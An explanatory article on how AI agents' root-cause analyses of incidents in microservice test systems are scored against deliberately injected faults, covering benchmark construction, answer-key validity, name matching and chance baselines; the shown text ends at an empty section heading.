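# Scoring AI-written root-cause analyses and incident postmortems against known injected faults

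## What is an incident diagnosis, and where does the known answer come from?

An incident is a period in which a running software system fails or degrades for its users. Root-cause analysis (RCA) means finding the fault that started an incident and explaining how it produced the symptoms. On-call engineers do this work under time pressure, and researchers now also give it to AI agents. These agents are language models that call diagnostic tools, read the output and decide what to inspect next. The agent finishes with a diagnosis report, which names a root cause and, where the task requires them, gives evidence, a timeline and a causal narrative. A postmortem is the longer document a team writes after an incident to cover its timeline, cause, impact and follow-up actions.

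Grading a diagnosis requires a correct answer to compare it with. After a real outage, the best available answer is the engineers' conclusion, which may be vague, incomplete or mistaken. With fault injection, the answer is known in advance because engineers break a chosen part of a test system, for instance by giving a service the wrong port number, and record what they did. This record is the ground truth, and an agent that investigates the resulting incident without seeing it should arrive at the same fault.

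### How one fault becomes many symptoms

Most test systems in this field are microservice applications, which consist of many small programs, or services, that send each other requests over a network. Each service has a narrow job, such as taking payments or converting currencies. Teams can change and deploy each service separately, but every service depends on others that it does not control. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two widely adopted test applications: OnlineBoutique, a web shop with 11 services, and TrainTicket, a ticket-booking system with 41. The services run in containers, which package a program with what it needs. Kubernetes, software for managing containers across many machines, groups them into pods and restarts them when they stop.

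Engineers observe a system through its telemetry, the data it records about itself. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as processor use or response time. Logs are messages that a component writes as events happen, with levels such as info, warning and error. Request traces record how components interact, and so show which services depend on which others. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* explains that the application's code must emit these signals before anyone can use them to ask why something is happening.

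An invented example, the payments incident, shows how a fault spreads. A shop's checkout service calls a payments service to charge the customer. At 14:02 someone lowers the payments service's memory limit. A container may not use more memory than its limit, according to Kubernetes' *Assign Memory Resources to Containers and Pods*. According to Google Cloud's documentation, when a container reaches its limit, the operating system first tries to reclaim memory inside the container and, if it cannot, kills processes there. If this kills the main process, Kubernetes marks the container "OOMKilled" (OOM stands for "out of memory") and, under most restart settings, starts it again. In the example, the restarted container soon hits the same limit.

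| Time | Event in the payments incident (invented) | Where an investigator could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The memory limit of the payments service drops | Configuration of the payments service |
| After 14:02 | Payments containers die and restart repeatedly | Container status "OOMKilled", restart counts |
| 14:04 | Checkout requests begin to time out | Checkout logs; request traces that stall at payments |
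| 14:07 | An alert fires on checkout's error rate | The alert itself |

Checkout's logs fill with errors and its error rate sets off the alert, although its code and configuration have not changed. The errors occur because its requests wait for a payments service that keeps crashing. The faulty component is payments, the fault type is a memory limit set too low, and the propagation path runs from payments through checkout to the customer. Faults can also spread between services that never call each other. Xu and colleagues give the example of containers that share a server.

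The most conspicuous component is a poor guess for the root cause. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026), the true root-cause component had the largest anomaly score in only 8% of incident windows, although it was among the candidates in 99%.

### Why researchers turned to injected faults

*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) was the first large attempt to grade model-written root causes. It used 44,340 real incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. The researchers trained several GPT-3-generation models on past incidents, then had them write the root cause of a new one from the title and summary it had when someone opened the ticket. In one sample ticket, a customer could not attach a virtual machine to a workspace and kept getting connection timeouts.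 The engineers' recorded cause was that the product did not support attaching a private machine directly to a public workspace. The models had no telemetry and called no tools, so the task was closer to informed guessing than to investigation.

Ahmed and colleagues used six automatic metrics to compare each guess with the text the engineers had written. Three measured shared words and phrases, and three estimated similarity of meaning. They also had 25 engineers who had resolved the incidents rate guesses for correctness and readability from 1 to 5.

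The small older model RoBERTa and the much larger Code-davinci-002 scored almost the same on BLEU-4, a metric that counts shared sequences of one to four words (4.21 and 4.24), but incident owners gave them mean correctness ratings of 1.56 and 2.56. Part of the gap in ratings arose because owners rated the best of several suggestions from Code-davinci-002, while RoBERTa offered only one. But RoBERTa also produced just 160 distinct root causes for 2,621 test incidents, and such generic sentences can score well on text similarity. Across models, the correlation between the word-overlap metrics and the owners' ratings ranged from −0.42 to +0.62. Ahmed and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from that range because there were so few interviews.

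Asking the owners is the better of the two methods, but it is hard to scale. Ahmed and colleagues found that even experts have difficulty judging an incident they did not work on, and that some owners could not clearly remember their own incidents after two months. The reference answers were also uneven. Some root-cause fields held only a link or a note that the problem had cleared by itself, so the team checked 3,000 test entries by hand and kept 2,621. Microsoft's confidentiality rules kept the team from releasing the data, so nobody outside could repeat the test. Similarity scoring nevertheless remained common. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) list several studies that rely on it and object that it can hide a partly wrong diagnosis.

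Injected faults avoid most of these difficulties. The cause is recorded before the investigation starts, the test system holds no customer data, other laboratories can reproduce the fault, and the answer is short enough for a program to compare. Microsoft Research built one of the early frameworks for this, AIOpsLab. According to *RIVA* (2026), it deploys microservice applications, injects faults, generates user traffic and exports the telemetry.

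Injection also lets experimenters compare the same system with and without a fault under the same traffic, which a real outage does not allow. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, planted a defect that made a payment service reject every transaction. Checkout, accounting and shipping degraded, but no infrastructure alarm fired. The study then ran the same application under the same traffic without the defect, so the only correct diagnosis was that there was no root cause.

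Fault injection gives better control but does not reproduce the distribution of naturally occurring incidents, according to the survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026).

### One injected fault, from healthy system to grade

A case from *Cloud-OpsBench* shows the whole procedure. A Kubernetes "Service" is a fixed network address that forwards requests to the pods whose labels match its selector, a list of required labels. In this case, the selector for OnlineBoutique's currency service does not match the labels on the pods that should receive its requests.

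1. The benchmark's software restores a clean deployment and confirms that it is healthy, which for a fault of this kind includes one successful request from end to end.
2. It applies the fault. The selector now demands the label "env=production", which the currency service's pods lack.
3. The symptom appears: the address has no pods behind it, so requests to the currency service have nowhere to go. A verification step confirms this, because some injected faults leave no visible effect.
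4. The agent under test receives a description of the observed failure that omits the faulty component and the mechanism. This plays the part of the 14:07 alert in the payments incident. The agent can also request alerts from detectors that watch for metrics crossing a threshold.
5. The agent investigates with a set of twelve tools and, in the main experiments, at most 20 steps. One sufficient route is to find the empty list of pods, read the selector, list the pods with their labels and compare the two.
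6. The agent submits its report, which here consists only of a component and a fault type, chosen from lists of allowed labels.
7. A program compares both fields with the ground truth, and the diagnosis counts as correct only if both match. The software also keeps the trajectory, the full record of the agent's tool calls and what they returned.

The record of an injection typically supplies the component, the fault type and the start time. For the payments incident, these would be the payments service, a memory limit set too low, and 14:02. In one test problem printed in *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a single file holds both the command that misconfigures the network port of a user service and the sentence that describes the expected root cause. The problem's author wrote that answer down rather than measuring it on the broken system.

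The injection record does not contain the propagation path, which is the route from the root cause to the service that raised the alarm. RCABench, another set of injected faults, labels each case's root cause but not this path. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) had to reconstruct it from the injection record, the telemetry before and after the fault, and a map of which TrainTicket services call which. Likewise, the injection record for the payments incident would not mention checkout.

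The record also doesn't list the observations that would prove the cause. Someone has to decide that the "OOMKilled" status and the lowered limit together distinguish this fault from an ordinary crash in the payments code. Wang and colleagues had annotators write down such observations for every case, with alternatives where different tools reveal the same fact. Two practitioners reviewed each annotation and a third settled disagreements, which led to revisions in 9.4% of the annotations. Clark and colleagues chose not to label propagation graphs for their own benchmark because they considered the work laborious, error-prone and hard to scale. Checking the named component and fault type is therefore easy once the injection has worked, but checking the explanation requires either more human labelling or a grader that can read prose.

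### Telemetry files, live systems and snapshots

Benchmarks also differ in how they present the incident to the agent. The simplest way is to provide a fixed set of telemetry files. *OpenRCA* contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with more than 68 GB of telemetry. A typical question gives a half-hour window and asks for some combination of component, start time and reason. One record, for example, lists a shipping service, 09:09:06 on 20 March 2022, and a heavy load of disk reads. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the files for one such window total roughly 2 GB. That is far more than a model can read at once, so the agent has to write code to search the files. In the runs that paper examined, the *OpenRCA* agent often left some files unopened and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found.

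Fixed files give every agent identical evidence and make tests easy to repeat. Wang and colleagues object that searching a supplied archive is a different skill from querying a system. In one of their TrainTicket cases, the agent starts with only a report of failed payments. It has to decide to look up the payment service's dependencies, pick out the order service, and request that service's logs, which contain evidence of a read-only database.

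An agent needs that skill to diagnose faults in a live test system. In *SREGym*, the agent queries metrics, logs and request traces and runs commands on a working cluster, while the benchmark can add unrelated disturbances such as a pod that crashes and recovers. The agent submits its diagnosis and then tries to repair the system, and the benchmark checks whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy. But the same injection does not always produce the same incident. Temporary load, scheduling decisions and requests already in flight can make the failure milder, longer or more widespread from one run to the next, so two agents may perform differently because they faced different incidents. Repeated runs average out these differences, but the evidence still varies between runs, and each run needs a fresh deployment, a warm-up, an injection, a check and a clean-up.

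*Cloud-OpsBench* takes a middle course by recording a snapshot. The benchmark's software breaks the live system once, calls the diagnostic tools in advance with the arguments that are valid for that case, and stores the responses, on average 599 per case for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket. Agents then choose their own queries and receive the stored responses. They all face the same incident, but a query outside the stored set returns an error or an empty result. They also cannot change the system. In the payments incident, an agent working from a snapshot could read the "OOMKilled" status and the lowered limit, but only an agent on a live system could raise the limit again and see whether checkout recovers.

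## When can the injected fault be trusted as the right answer?

An injection record proves only that someone changed a test system. It can serve as an answer key if that change caused the incident and the evidence available to the agent points to the change rather than to something else. In the invented payments incident, someone lowers the payments service's memory limit and checkout starts to fail. This incident could be a flawed test case for several reasons.

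| Problem with the answer key | How it could arise in the payments incident |
|---|---|
| The fault has no effect | The new limit is still above what the payments service uses |
| The system recovers by itself | An automatic process restores the old limit before any container dies |
| The telemetry does not show the fault | The agent has no tool that displays container status or memory limits |
| Two causes look alike | A memory leak in the payments code would kill containers in the same way |
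| Another real fault is present | Checkout has a defect of its own that nobody recorded |

If the injected fault had no effect or the system recovered, an agent that correctly reports a healthy system is marked wrong. An agent can also be marked wrong for finding an unrecorded defect in the checkout service. Missing telemetry and look-alike causes are harder to deal with, because the answer key is correct but the agent has no fair way to reach that answer.

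### Injections that do nothing

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often injected faults fail to produce an incident. They ran 9,152 injections of 31 fault types on a 50-service version of TrainTicket, sampling at random within each category of fault. Of these injections, 84.4% had no effect a user would have noticed. The 1,430 cases they kept cover only 25 fault types because the other six never caused a visible failure.

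Many injections were too weak or too strong. A stress fault starts an extra process that competes with the service for processor time or memory. If the process uses too little, the service runs as before, and if it uses too much, the operating system may kill the process, which ends the fault. Nearly all the processor and memory stress injections fell outside the narrow range in between. Other injections altered functions that the simulated users never triggered. Aborting requests between services, however, caused a visible failure every time.

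A fault entered the benchmark only if it disturbed what users experience at the system's entry points. For each injection, the team recorded four minutes of normal operation and four minutes of failure. They kept the case if the request success rate fell by a statistically significant amount or response times exceeded a limit, such as ten seconds.

TrainTicket also had faults of its own. Several services had default memory settings too small for the benchmark's heavier traffic, and their response times jumped unpredictably even when no fault was injected. Unfixed, these problems would have been a second real cause in cases labelled only with the injected fault. Fang and colleagues fixed them first and redeployed the application after every injection so that one fault could not carry over into the next case. They excluded an older dataset, GAIA, from their comparison because its logs reflect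 many injected faults while its labels cover only a small subset.

The labels come from the injection parameters and form a hierarchy: service, pod, container, and the function where the fault applies. A fault in a function implies a fault in the service that contains it, so one label works for grading both coarse and precise answers. The published comparison uses only the service level, the only one all the tested methods share.

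Fang and colleagues concede that requiring a user-visible effect excludes runs with subtle but real degradations. The excluded runs are therefore unreliable as fault-free controls, since an agent that finds a fault in one may be right.

Eleven published methods averaged 0.21 in top-1 accuracy on the new benchmark, and the best reached 0.37. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which a method's first suspect is the true cause. These methods use statistics, dependency graphs or trained models rather than language-model agents. Fang and colleagues' filter removes silent faults by checking that users were affected, but it does not check that the telemetry can identify the cause. Some of the low scores may therefore come from cases that nobody could solve with the data supplied. Almost every method scored near zero on one kind of address-lookup fault and on clock errors, and Fang and colleagues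 suggest that the telemetry may hold too little information to diagnose them. They also deliberately left some components, such as databases, unmonitored to imitate gaps in real monitoring.

### Faults that are too easy, and faults that barely show

The same researchers asked whether finding the faults in older datasets requires any causal reasoning. They wrote SimpleRCA, a set of rules that raises an alert when a service's metrics cross a threshold, its response times reach a multiple of normal, or its logs contain many lines with words such as "ERROR". It then blames the service with the most alerts.

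SimpleRCA had higher top-1 accuracy than the published method on seven of eleven sub-datasets from four public benchmarks, and lower accuracy on the other four. On one TrainTicket dataset it scored 0.93, while Nezha, the method released with that data, scored 0.87. Its clearest losses were on the two Eadro datasets (0.81 against 0.99 and 0.83 against 0.97), but Fang and colleagues attribute most of the published method's accuracy there to overlap between training and test cases. Six of the seven wins were against BARO, which uses only metrics, so they are weak evidence about methods that also use logs and request traces.

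The rules succeed because of how the faults show up. In 68% of 737 older cases, only the injected service had pronounced symptoms. The labels in these cases may be correct, but a correct answer is weak evidence of diagnostic skill. In another 18%, no service had pronounced symptoms, so the validity of the answer key is in doubt. That 18% depends on a crude criterion for pronounced symptoms, such as a metric or error count at twice its normal average, which would miss a service that stops receiving requests. Only 14% of cases had stronger symptoms in another service than in the injected one.

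The top-1 accuracy of SimpleRCA, which uses simple rules, fell to 0.28 on the new benchmark. That is still above the average of the eleven published methods, and SimpleRCA ranked the true cause among its top five candidates in 80% of cases, more often than any of them.

### Checking a case before admitting it

Wang and colleagues try to repair a failed injection before they discard it. For each candidate case in *Cloud-OpsBench*, a language model drafts a plan that contains the injection commands and a list of assertions to test afterwards. The assertions cover three things:

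- **Activation.** The condition that causes the fault is in force at the intended component. In the payments incident, the lower memory limit applies.
- **Local failure.** The component fails in the expected way, so payments containers die with the status "OOMKilled".
- **Wider symptom.** Where the plan predicts an effect elsewhere, that effect appears, so checkout requests time out.

A verifier checks these against the cluster's state, events, logs and metrics, and against the results of connection attempts. Activating the fault is not enough, because Kubernetes may compensate for it. For example, one planned fault puts a "taint" on a server, a mark that keeps new pods off it, to leave a pod with nowhere to run. If another server is eligible, Kubernetes can place the pod there and nothing fails.

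When an assertion fails, the verifier reports the likely reason, such as a missing precondition or too weak a disturbance. The model may change the target or the settings, but it must keep the fault mechanism and the success criteria. The software then restores a clean system and tries again, and it rejects a case that still fails after three corrections. Of 800 plans, 46 failed to produce stable or diagnosable symptoms, leaving the benchmark's 754 cases. This rejection rate of about 6% is not comparable with the 84.4% on TrainTicket, because Wang and colleagues count plans after repair, while Fang and colleagues count raw injections.

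In a later check for missing telemetry, Wang and colleagues keep a case only if the agent's tools can retrieve every fact that annotators consider necessary for the diagnosis. Look-alike causes are less well covered, because the assertions confirm that the expected signs are present but don't test whether a different fault would have produced the same signs.

### The disputed labels in *OpenRCA*

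The labels in an existing dataset can only be checked retrospectively. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* argues that an investigator cannot reliably recover some of *OpenRCA*'s labelled causes from the telemetry supplied. Its three examples all come from the benchmark's banking system, and they need separate scrutiny because Traversal sells a competing root-cause product and uses the article to promote it.

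In the case called Bank 0, the label is high memory usage on the database Mysql02 at 14:57 on 4 March 2021. According to Traversal, memory use stood at about 98% before, during and after that minute. If so, an agent could only guess the fault's start time from this metric. The conclusion that nobody can recover the fault goes beyond this evidence, because Traversal describes only the memory series, and other metrics from Mysql02 might have changed at 14:57. An agent asked only for the component might score by noticing that the database's memory is nearly full, without detecting the injected fault.

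The label for Bank 47 is high processor load in the Java software on IG01, at 21:06 the same day. Traversal reports that IG01 and its counterpart IG02 behaved almost identically, and that IG01's response times fell during the incident. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, an independent paper, partly supports this. It found that a standard threshold flags the response times of IG01 and IG02 as high in 97–98% of windows with no fault. When these two components have slow requests during an incident, one of them is the labelled cause only 7–14% of the time. Response times are therefore poor evidence for or against IG01. Checking the label requires knowing whether processor load differed between IG01 and IG02 at 21:06, which neither source reports.

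The third example, Bank 60, is the weakest. Traversal argues that the labelled component, apache01, had fewer anomalies than many of the 13 components that looked abnormal and was missing from the request traces. The missing traces do make the case harder, but having fewer anomalies is normal in this banking data, where the true component rarely has the largest anomaly score.

No independent source settles these three cases, but a broader screening suggests that the problem exists across the field. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) screened 542 cases from eight public datasets, including *OpenRCA*, and only 348 passed. They most often excluded cases because the period before the fault was already abnormal (69 cases) or because the telemetry showed no evidence of the fault (56 cases). They rejected a case for lack of evidence only if both a language model and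 an automatic check found none. These counts combine all eight datasets, so they don't give an error rate for *OpenRCA*.

Bi and colleagues then tested agents on 90 of the surviving cases, 14 of them from *OpenRCA*, without giving the agents the answers. Averaged across three mid-priced models, the three simplest set-ups, which let the model decide how to investigate, ranked the right component first in 65–77% of cases, compared with 5.5% for a random ranking. This suggests that agents can identify at least the labelled component in most cases that survive screening.

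*OpenRCA*'s online-shop system, Market, has a different weakness, in the timing of its faults. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* audited the layout of 70 labelled causes in one of Market's two deployments, without judging whether the labels were correct. The median gap between injections was 26.6 minutes, shorter than a question's half-hour window, so the effects of one fault can run into the next fault's window. An agent instructed to prefer the earliest anomaly placed 44% of its start times exactly on a window boundary, where no injected fault can begin. The researchers suspect that it was detecting lingering effects of the preceding fault, although they did not test this. If so, the agent answered the question wrongly even though it had detected the effects of a real fault.

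### Reasoning gaps and data ambiguity

When an agent gives a wrong answer, either the agent or the evidence may be at fault. The same July 2026 study used a second agent to try to determine which. After the first agent had diagnosed the 70 Market cases, the second received the correct answer, the first agent's reasoning, and the abnormal metric readings for the labelled component. It could also search request traces and logs. It tried to reason from the evidence to the known answer. If it found a signal for that answer in the evidence, the error counted as a reasoning gap; otherwise, it counted as data ambiguity. The second agent judged the component, fault type and start time separately.

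| Part of the answer | Correct | Reasoning gap | Data ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Fault type | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this count, only 10 of 130 errors (7.7%) were due to the data. One of the reasoning gaps is easy to accept because the evidence favoured the right answer. The true cause was heavy disk reading by the shipping service, which the first agent listed as a suspect with the right start time. The agent then dismissed shipping because its trouble began later than the checkout service's, although shipping had read about 155 times as much data.

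The method does not always require that comparison. An agent that knows the answer can look for facts that fit it and ignore a rival cause that they fit equally well. In Bank 47, an agent told "IG01" could find abnormal readings on IG01 and never check whether IG02 had the same ones. The researchers acknowledge this problem and call their count of data ambiguity a lower bound. The study does not report testing this directly by giving the second agent a plausible wrong answer and recording how often it still builds a path. If the agent often succeeded, a path to the right answer would be weak evidence.

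As a check, two site reliability engineers from the researchers' own organisation, who were not authors, labelled 30 of the errors, including all ten attributed to the data. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.70 and 0.92 between each engineer and the second agent, and 0.63 between the two engineers. But the engineers, like the agent, saw the correct answer, so they could share its bias. The check shows that people apply the two categories in much the same way, but not that an investigator without the answer would have found it.

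The data-ambiguity label can also be wrong in the other direction, because evidence that is ambiguous after extraction may be clear in the full data. In one case the cause was repeated retransmission of network packets by the cart service, but none of the 253 abnormal readings extracted for that service showed it. The researchers attribute this to the thresholds used to extract the readings, not to the telemetry itself.

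The researchers' next experiment gives better evidence. They turned the second agent's reports into general rules for telling faults apart, then gave the rules to an agent that diagnosed faults in Market's other deployment without seeing the answers. It solved 28 of 78 cases, up from 11. For heavy disk reads in a container, it named the fault type correctly in all six scored instances, after getting none without the rules. The earlier errors on those instances were true reasoning gaps, because the evidence was sufficient once the agent knew how to read it. For packet retransmission, the agent got none of nine with or without the rules, and it is still unclear whether the data or the rules were inadequate.

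### When the evidence fits two causes

Before any agent runs, a grader should name the strongest rival to the recorded cause in each case and look for evidence that would distinguish the two and that the agent could retrieve with its own tools. In the payments incident, dead containers marked "OOMKilled" fit both a memory limit set too low and a memory leak in the code. *Cloud-OpsBench* has cases of both kinds. A configuration history that shows the limit dropping at 14:02 favours the first explanation, and source code that never releases memory would favour the second. If the agent can retrieve evidence that decides between them, the grader can keep the recorded cause as the right answer and mark the rival wrong.

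If no such evidence exists, requiring the recorded answer rewards lucky guesses. The grader can instead score only the part of the answer that the evidence supports. Here, that means crediting "payments" and ignoring the fault type. In Bank 0, it would mean ignoring the start time if no other metric changed at 14:57. Where the evidence can't distinguish between components, as may be true of IG01 and IG02, the grader can accept either name or remove the case. The grader has to fix the list of acceptable answers in advance, or an agent could raise its score by naming everything that looks abnormal. If a second real fault was active, the answer key should include it too.

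Repeated failure by agents is not enough reason to remove a case. Counting only wrong answers would make the shipping-service error look like bad data, but the agent had the deciding evidence and dismissed it. Truly ambiguous cases are also worth keeping, in a separate set where the best report names both candidate causes and the check that would distinguish them.

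## How is the named component and fault type matched to the injected fault?

Once a case has a sound answer key, a program can compare the component and fault type in a diagnosis report with the recorded ones. The program needs rules for names that differ from the key in form or level of detail. In the invented payments incident, the answer key contains "payments" and "memory limit set too low", while three agents might blame "payments pod 7f9", "payments service" and "checkout". The grader should set the rules before seeing any answers, because rules written afterwards can favour a particular agent.

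### From the report to a match

The matching takes five steps:

1. Extract the two fields. Benchmarks usually make the agent put them in fixed places where a program can find them. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang and colleagues count a missing or invalid field as wrong, so a formatting error costs as much as a wrong diagnosis.
2. Normalise the names by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as capital letters or the word "service". Xu and colleagues standardised the names in *OpenRCA* because its source datasets followed different conventions. Removing too much merges different components. In *OpenRCA*'s online shop, for example, "frontend-0" and "frontend-1" are separate pods, so the grader cannot simply delete digits.
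3. Map aliases. If engineers also call the payments service "billing", a table prepared in advance should map both names to one label.
4. Settle the level of detail, and convert the answer to the level of the answer key where that is possible.
5. Compare each field with the key.

The fourth step needs the most judgement because components are nested. A service usually has several identical pods behind it. A deployment is the Kubernetes object that holds the settings for those pods, including their memory limit. The pods run on nodes, the machines of the cluster. If the answer key for the payments incident is at service level, the answers should score as follows.

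| Component named | Relation to the injected fault | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Payments service | The labelled component | Correct |
| Payments deployment | Holds the lowered limit and belongs only to payments | Correct |
| Payments pod 7f9 | One of the pods that keep crashing | Correct at service level |
| Node that runs pod 7f9 | Healthy machine that may also run other services | Wrong |
| Checkout | Shows the symptom | Wrong |

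Pod 7f9 belongs to only one service, so the grader can convert the answer to "payments" without guessing. The answer is still less accurate than "payments service", because the lowered limit applies to every payments pod and replacing one of them would not help. Some answer keys label pod faults and service faults separately. In *OpenRCA*'s online shop, for example, each service runs on four pods, and the failure of all four is labeled as a service-level fault. A grader using such a key should mark "payments pod 7f9" wrong.

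The grader can only convert a specific name to a more general one. If the key names one pod of the shipping service and the agent answers "shipping service", that answer covers four pods, and the grader has no basis for picking the right one for the agent.

The grader also needs a rule for which relations permit conversion. Riddell and colleagues built a map of each system with separate "instance of" and "hosted on" links. They gave the map to agents to help them diagnose faults, but a grader could use the same distinction. It can follow an "instance of" link from a pod to its service, but it should not follow a "hosted on" link from a pod to its node, because a fault in one is not a fault in the other.

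"Checkout" is the wrong answer even though checkout is failing, because the task is to find where the incident started. An agent can name checkout just by reading the alert. Xu and colleagues give a similar case, in which the cause was in the product catalogue service. GPT-4o named that service correctly under the standard instructions. When it was told to analyse the data step by step first, it named the shop's front end instead, which had by far the longest response times. A grader that accepted any affected component would have marked both answers correct.

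Fault types need the same treatment. "Container ran out of memory because its limit was too low" should match the recorded fault type, but "memory problem" should not, because it would also cover a memory leak in the payments code.

### What separate scores reveal

Component accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent names the right component, and fault-type accuracy is the share in which it names the right fault type. Joint accuracy is the share in which it gets both right, so it can't exceed either of the other two. Subtracting joint accuracy from component accuracy gives the share of cases in which the agent got only the component right, and the same subtraction works for fault type.

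Wang and colleagues report all three scores for eleven models. Two of their results show opposite patterns. The last three rows are calculated from the first three by subtraction.

| | GPT-5 on OnlineBoutique | Qwen3.5-Plus on TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|
| Component accuracy | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Fault-type accuracy | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Joint accuracy | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Only the component right | 0.18 | 0.03 |
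| Only the fault type right | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Neither right | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The joint scores are close, but the agents need different improvements. GPT-5 usually found the faulty component in the web shop but often failed to say what was wrong with it. Qwen3.5-Plus more often recognised the fault type in the ticket-booking system but attributed it to the wrong component.

Wang and colleagues attribute the first pattern to how faults show up in OnlineBoutique. Pod states, events and logs often point directly to the affected component, but different faults in that component can look alike. For example, Kubernetes treats a working container as unhealthy whether its health check uses the wrong port or the wrong protocol. High processor load may come from an injected stress process or a busy loop in the service's own code, and the agent has to read the code to tell which.

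TrainTicket has gateways and shared databases, so one faulty component can cause errors in many others. When the shared database fails, the error messages appear in the logs of the services that use it. An agent may correctly read "database is read-only" in the order service's log but then wrongly name the order service as the faulty component. In another TrainTicket case, the login service is the right answer because its configuration contains the wrong port for a healthy database. The agent has to determine whether the fault is in the database or in the service that connects to it.

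The contrast in the table holds for only some models. All eleven had higher component than fault-type accuracy on OnlineBoutique, but only four had the reverse on TrainTicket, and of those four only Qwen3.5-Plus had a large gap. GPT-5 was almost balanced there, at 0.70 and 0.71. The averages suggest that component accuracy falls more than fault-type accuracy in the larger system. Mean component accuracy fell from 0.75 on OnlineBoutique to 0.59 on TrainTicket, and mean fault-type accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.54. But the two sets of cases contain different mixes of faults, so size may not be the only reason.

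Joint accuracy averaged 0.59 on OnlineBoutique, where GLM-5.1 scored highest at 0.78, and 0.49 on TrainTicket, where GPT-5 scored highest at 0.68. Scores differed greatly between kinds of fault. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 scored 0.88 on the cases labelled easy, 0.89 on the medium ones and zero on the hard ones. The hard cases are performance faults such as network delay, where pods can look healthy and the injection leaves no explicit clue. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on them, with 0.29.

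A further experiment changed only the software that runs the agent, keeping the model (GLM-5.1) and the limit of 50 tool calls fixed. On TrainTicket, replacing a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls with Codex, a coding-agent program, raised component accuracy from 0.62 to 0.80, fault-type accuracy from 0.60 to 0.69, and joint accuracy from 0.55 to 0.67.

The usefulness of a half-right answer depends on the task. Xu and colleagues note that engineers who only want to redirect traffic away from a failed container need to know the component but not the fault type. In the payments incident, "payments" alone would send the on-call engineer to the right service, but choosing a repair would also require knowing whether the fault was a low limit or a memory leak. Joint accuracy gives no credit for half-right answers, which is a good reason to publish all three scores.

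### How *OpenRCA* scores component, reason and time

*OpenRCA* adds the start time as a third field and calls the fault type the "reason". Each question requires the agent to identify one, two or all three fields, which makes seven possible combinations. The agent gets one point if every requested field is right and zero otherwise. If the half-hour window contains several failures, the agent must answer correctly for all of them.

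The grader scores only the fields requested in the question. In one banking case, the agent had to name only the component, and it correctly named the server Tomcat01. It earned the full point even though it gave the reason as lost network packets and the recorded reason was network latency. That score is fair for that question, but it does not mean that the agent explained the failure.

Xu and colleagues accept a start time within one minute of the recorded one. They adopted this tolerance when they reduced the telemetry to one value per minute to fit it into a model's input, which made it unreasonable to require greater precision.

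*OpenRCA*'s headline score gives no partial credit, but the paper separately reports a "Partial" figure, the percentage of questions with at least one requested field right. Its own agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 11.34% on the strict measure and 17.31% on the looser one. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* uses "Partial" to mean the average credit per case, so the two papers' "Partial" figures are not comparable. An answer with two of three requested fields right counts as a full success under *OpenRCA*'s definition and, if the fields are weighted equally, as two-thirds of one under the other.

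Strict scores also depend heavily on how many fields each question requests. The Claude 3.5 agent solved 16.8% of the questions about one field, 9.1% of those about two, and none of those about three. Newer models do better. According to the counts implied by *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, the same kind of agent running on GPT-5.2 solved 74 of the 335 cases, or 22%. Strict matching can also hide partly correct answers. In the same study, RCLAgent, which outputs only a ranked list of components, ranked the right component first in 8 of 70 cases but scored zero because none of those eight questions asked for the component alone.

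### What would a guess score?

An agent that picks at random from a list of *n* labels is right with probability 1/*n*. Xu and colleagues calculate this probability for each of their three systems and average the results, weighted by the number of cases. For the reason field, this gives (51/5 + 136/8 + 148/15) / 335, or 11.1%. The last row of the table extends their method to an agent that guesses both fields independently.

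| Field | Telecom (51 cases) | Bank (136 cases) | Market (148 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 1/15 | 1/14 | 1/44 | 4.9% |
| Reason | 1/5 | 1/8 | 1/15 | 11.1% |
| Both | 1/75 | 1/112 | 1/660 | 0.6% |

Raw scores on different fields therefore need different baselines. For the reason, an accuracy of 12% is barely better than guessing, but for the component it is more than twice the chance rate. The chance rate for the component would be slightly lower, at 4.0%, if the agent chose among every component that the paper describes as a possible cause (43 in Telecom and 56 in Market).

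Xu and colleagues put chance for the start time at one minute in thirty, or 3.3%, which looks too low. If a guess may be up to a minute early or late, it covers two minutes of the window, and chance is about 6.7%. They concluded that the reason was the hardest field because scores for it improved least on chance. The Claude 3.5 agent beat chance by 8.6 percentage points for the reason and 10.9 for the time. With chance at 6.7%, the gain for the time falls to 7.6 points, and time becomes the hardest field. The order also reverses for the GPT-4o agent, though only by a fraction of a point. The reason is still the hardest field for both Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o when they receive telemetry preselected by engineers instead of searching for it.

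Random guessing is also a weak baseline. If a third of a benchmark's cases had the same fault type, an agent could score 33% on that field by always naming that type. The component and fault type are not independent in practice, either. *Cloud-OpsBench* has 57 fault types, so a random guess at the type would be right 1.8% of the time. But a label such as "MysqlInvalidPort" applies only to components that connect to a MySQL database, so an agent that has the type right has already narrowed down the component. Published scores should therefore come with both the chance rate and the score from always giving the most common pair of labels.

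### Closed lists and free text

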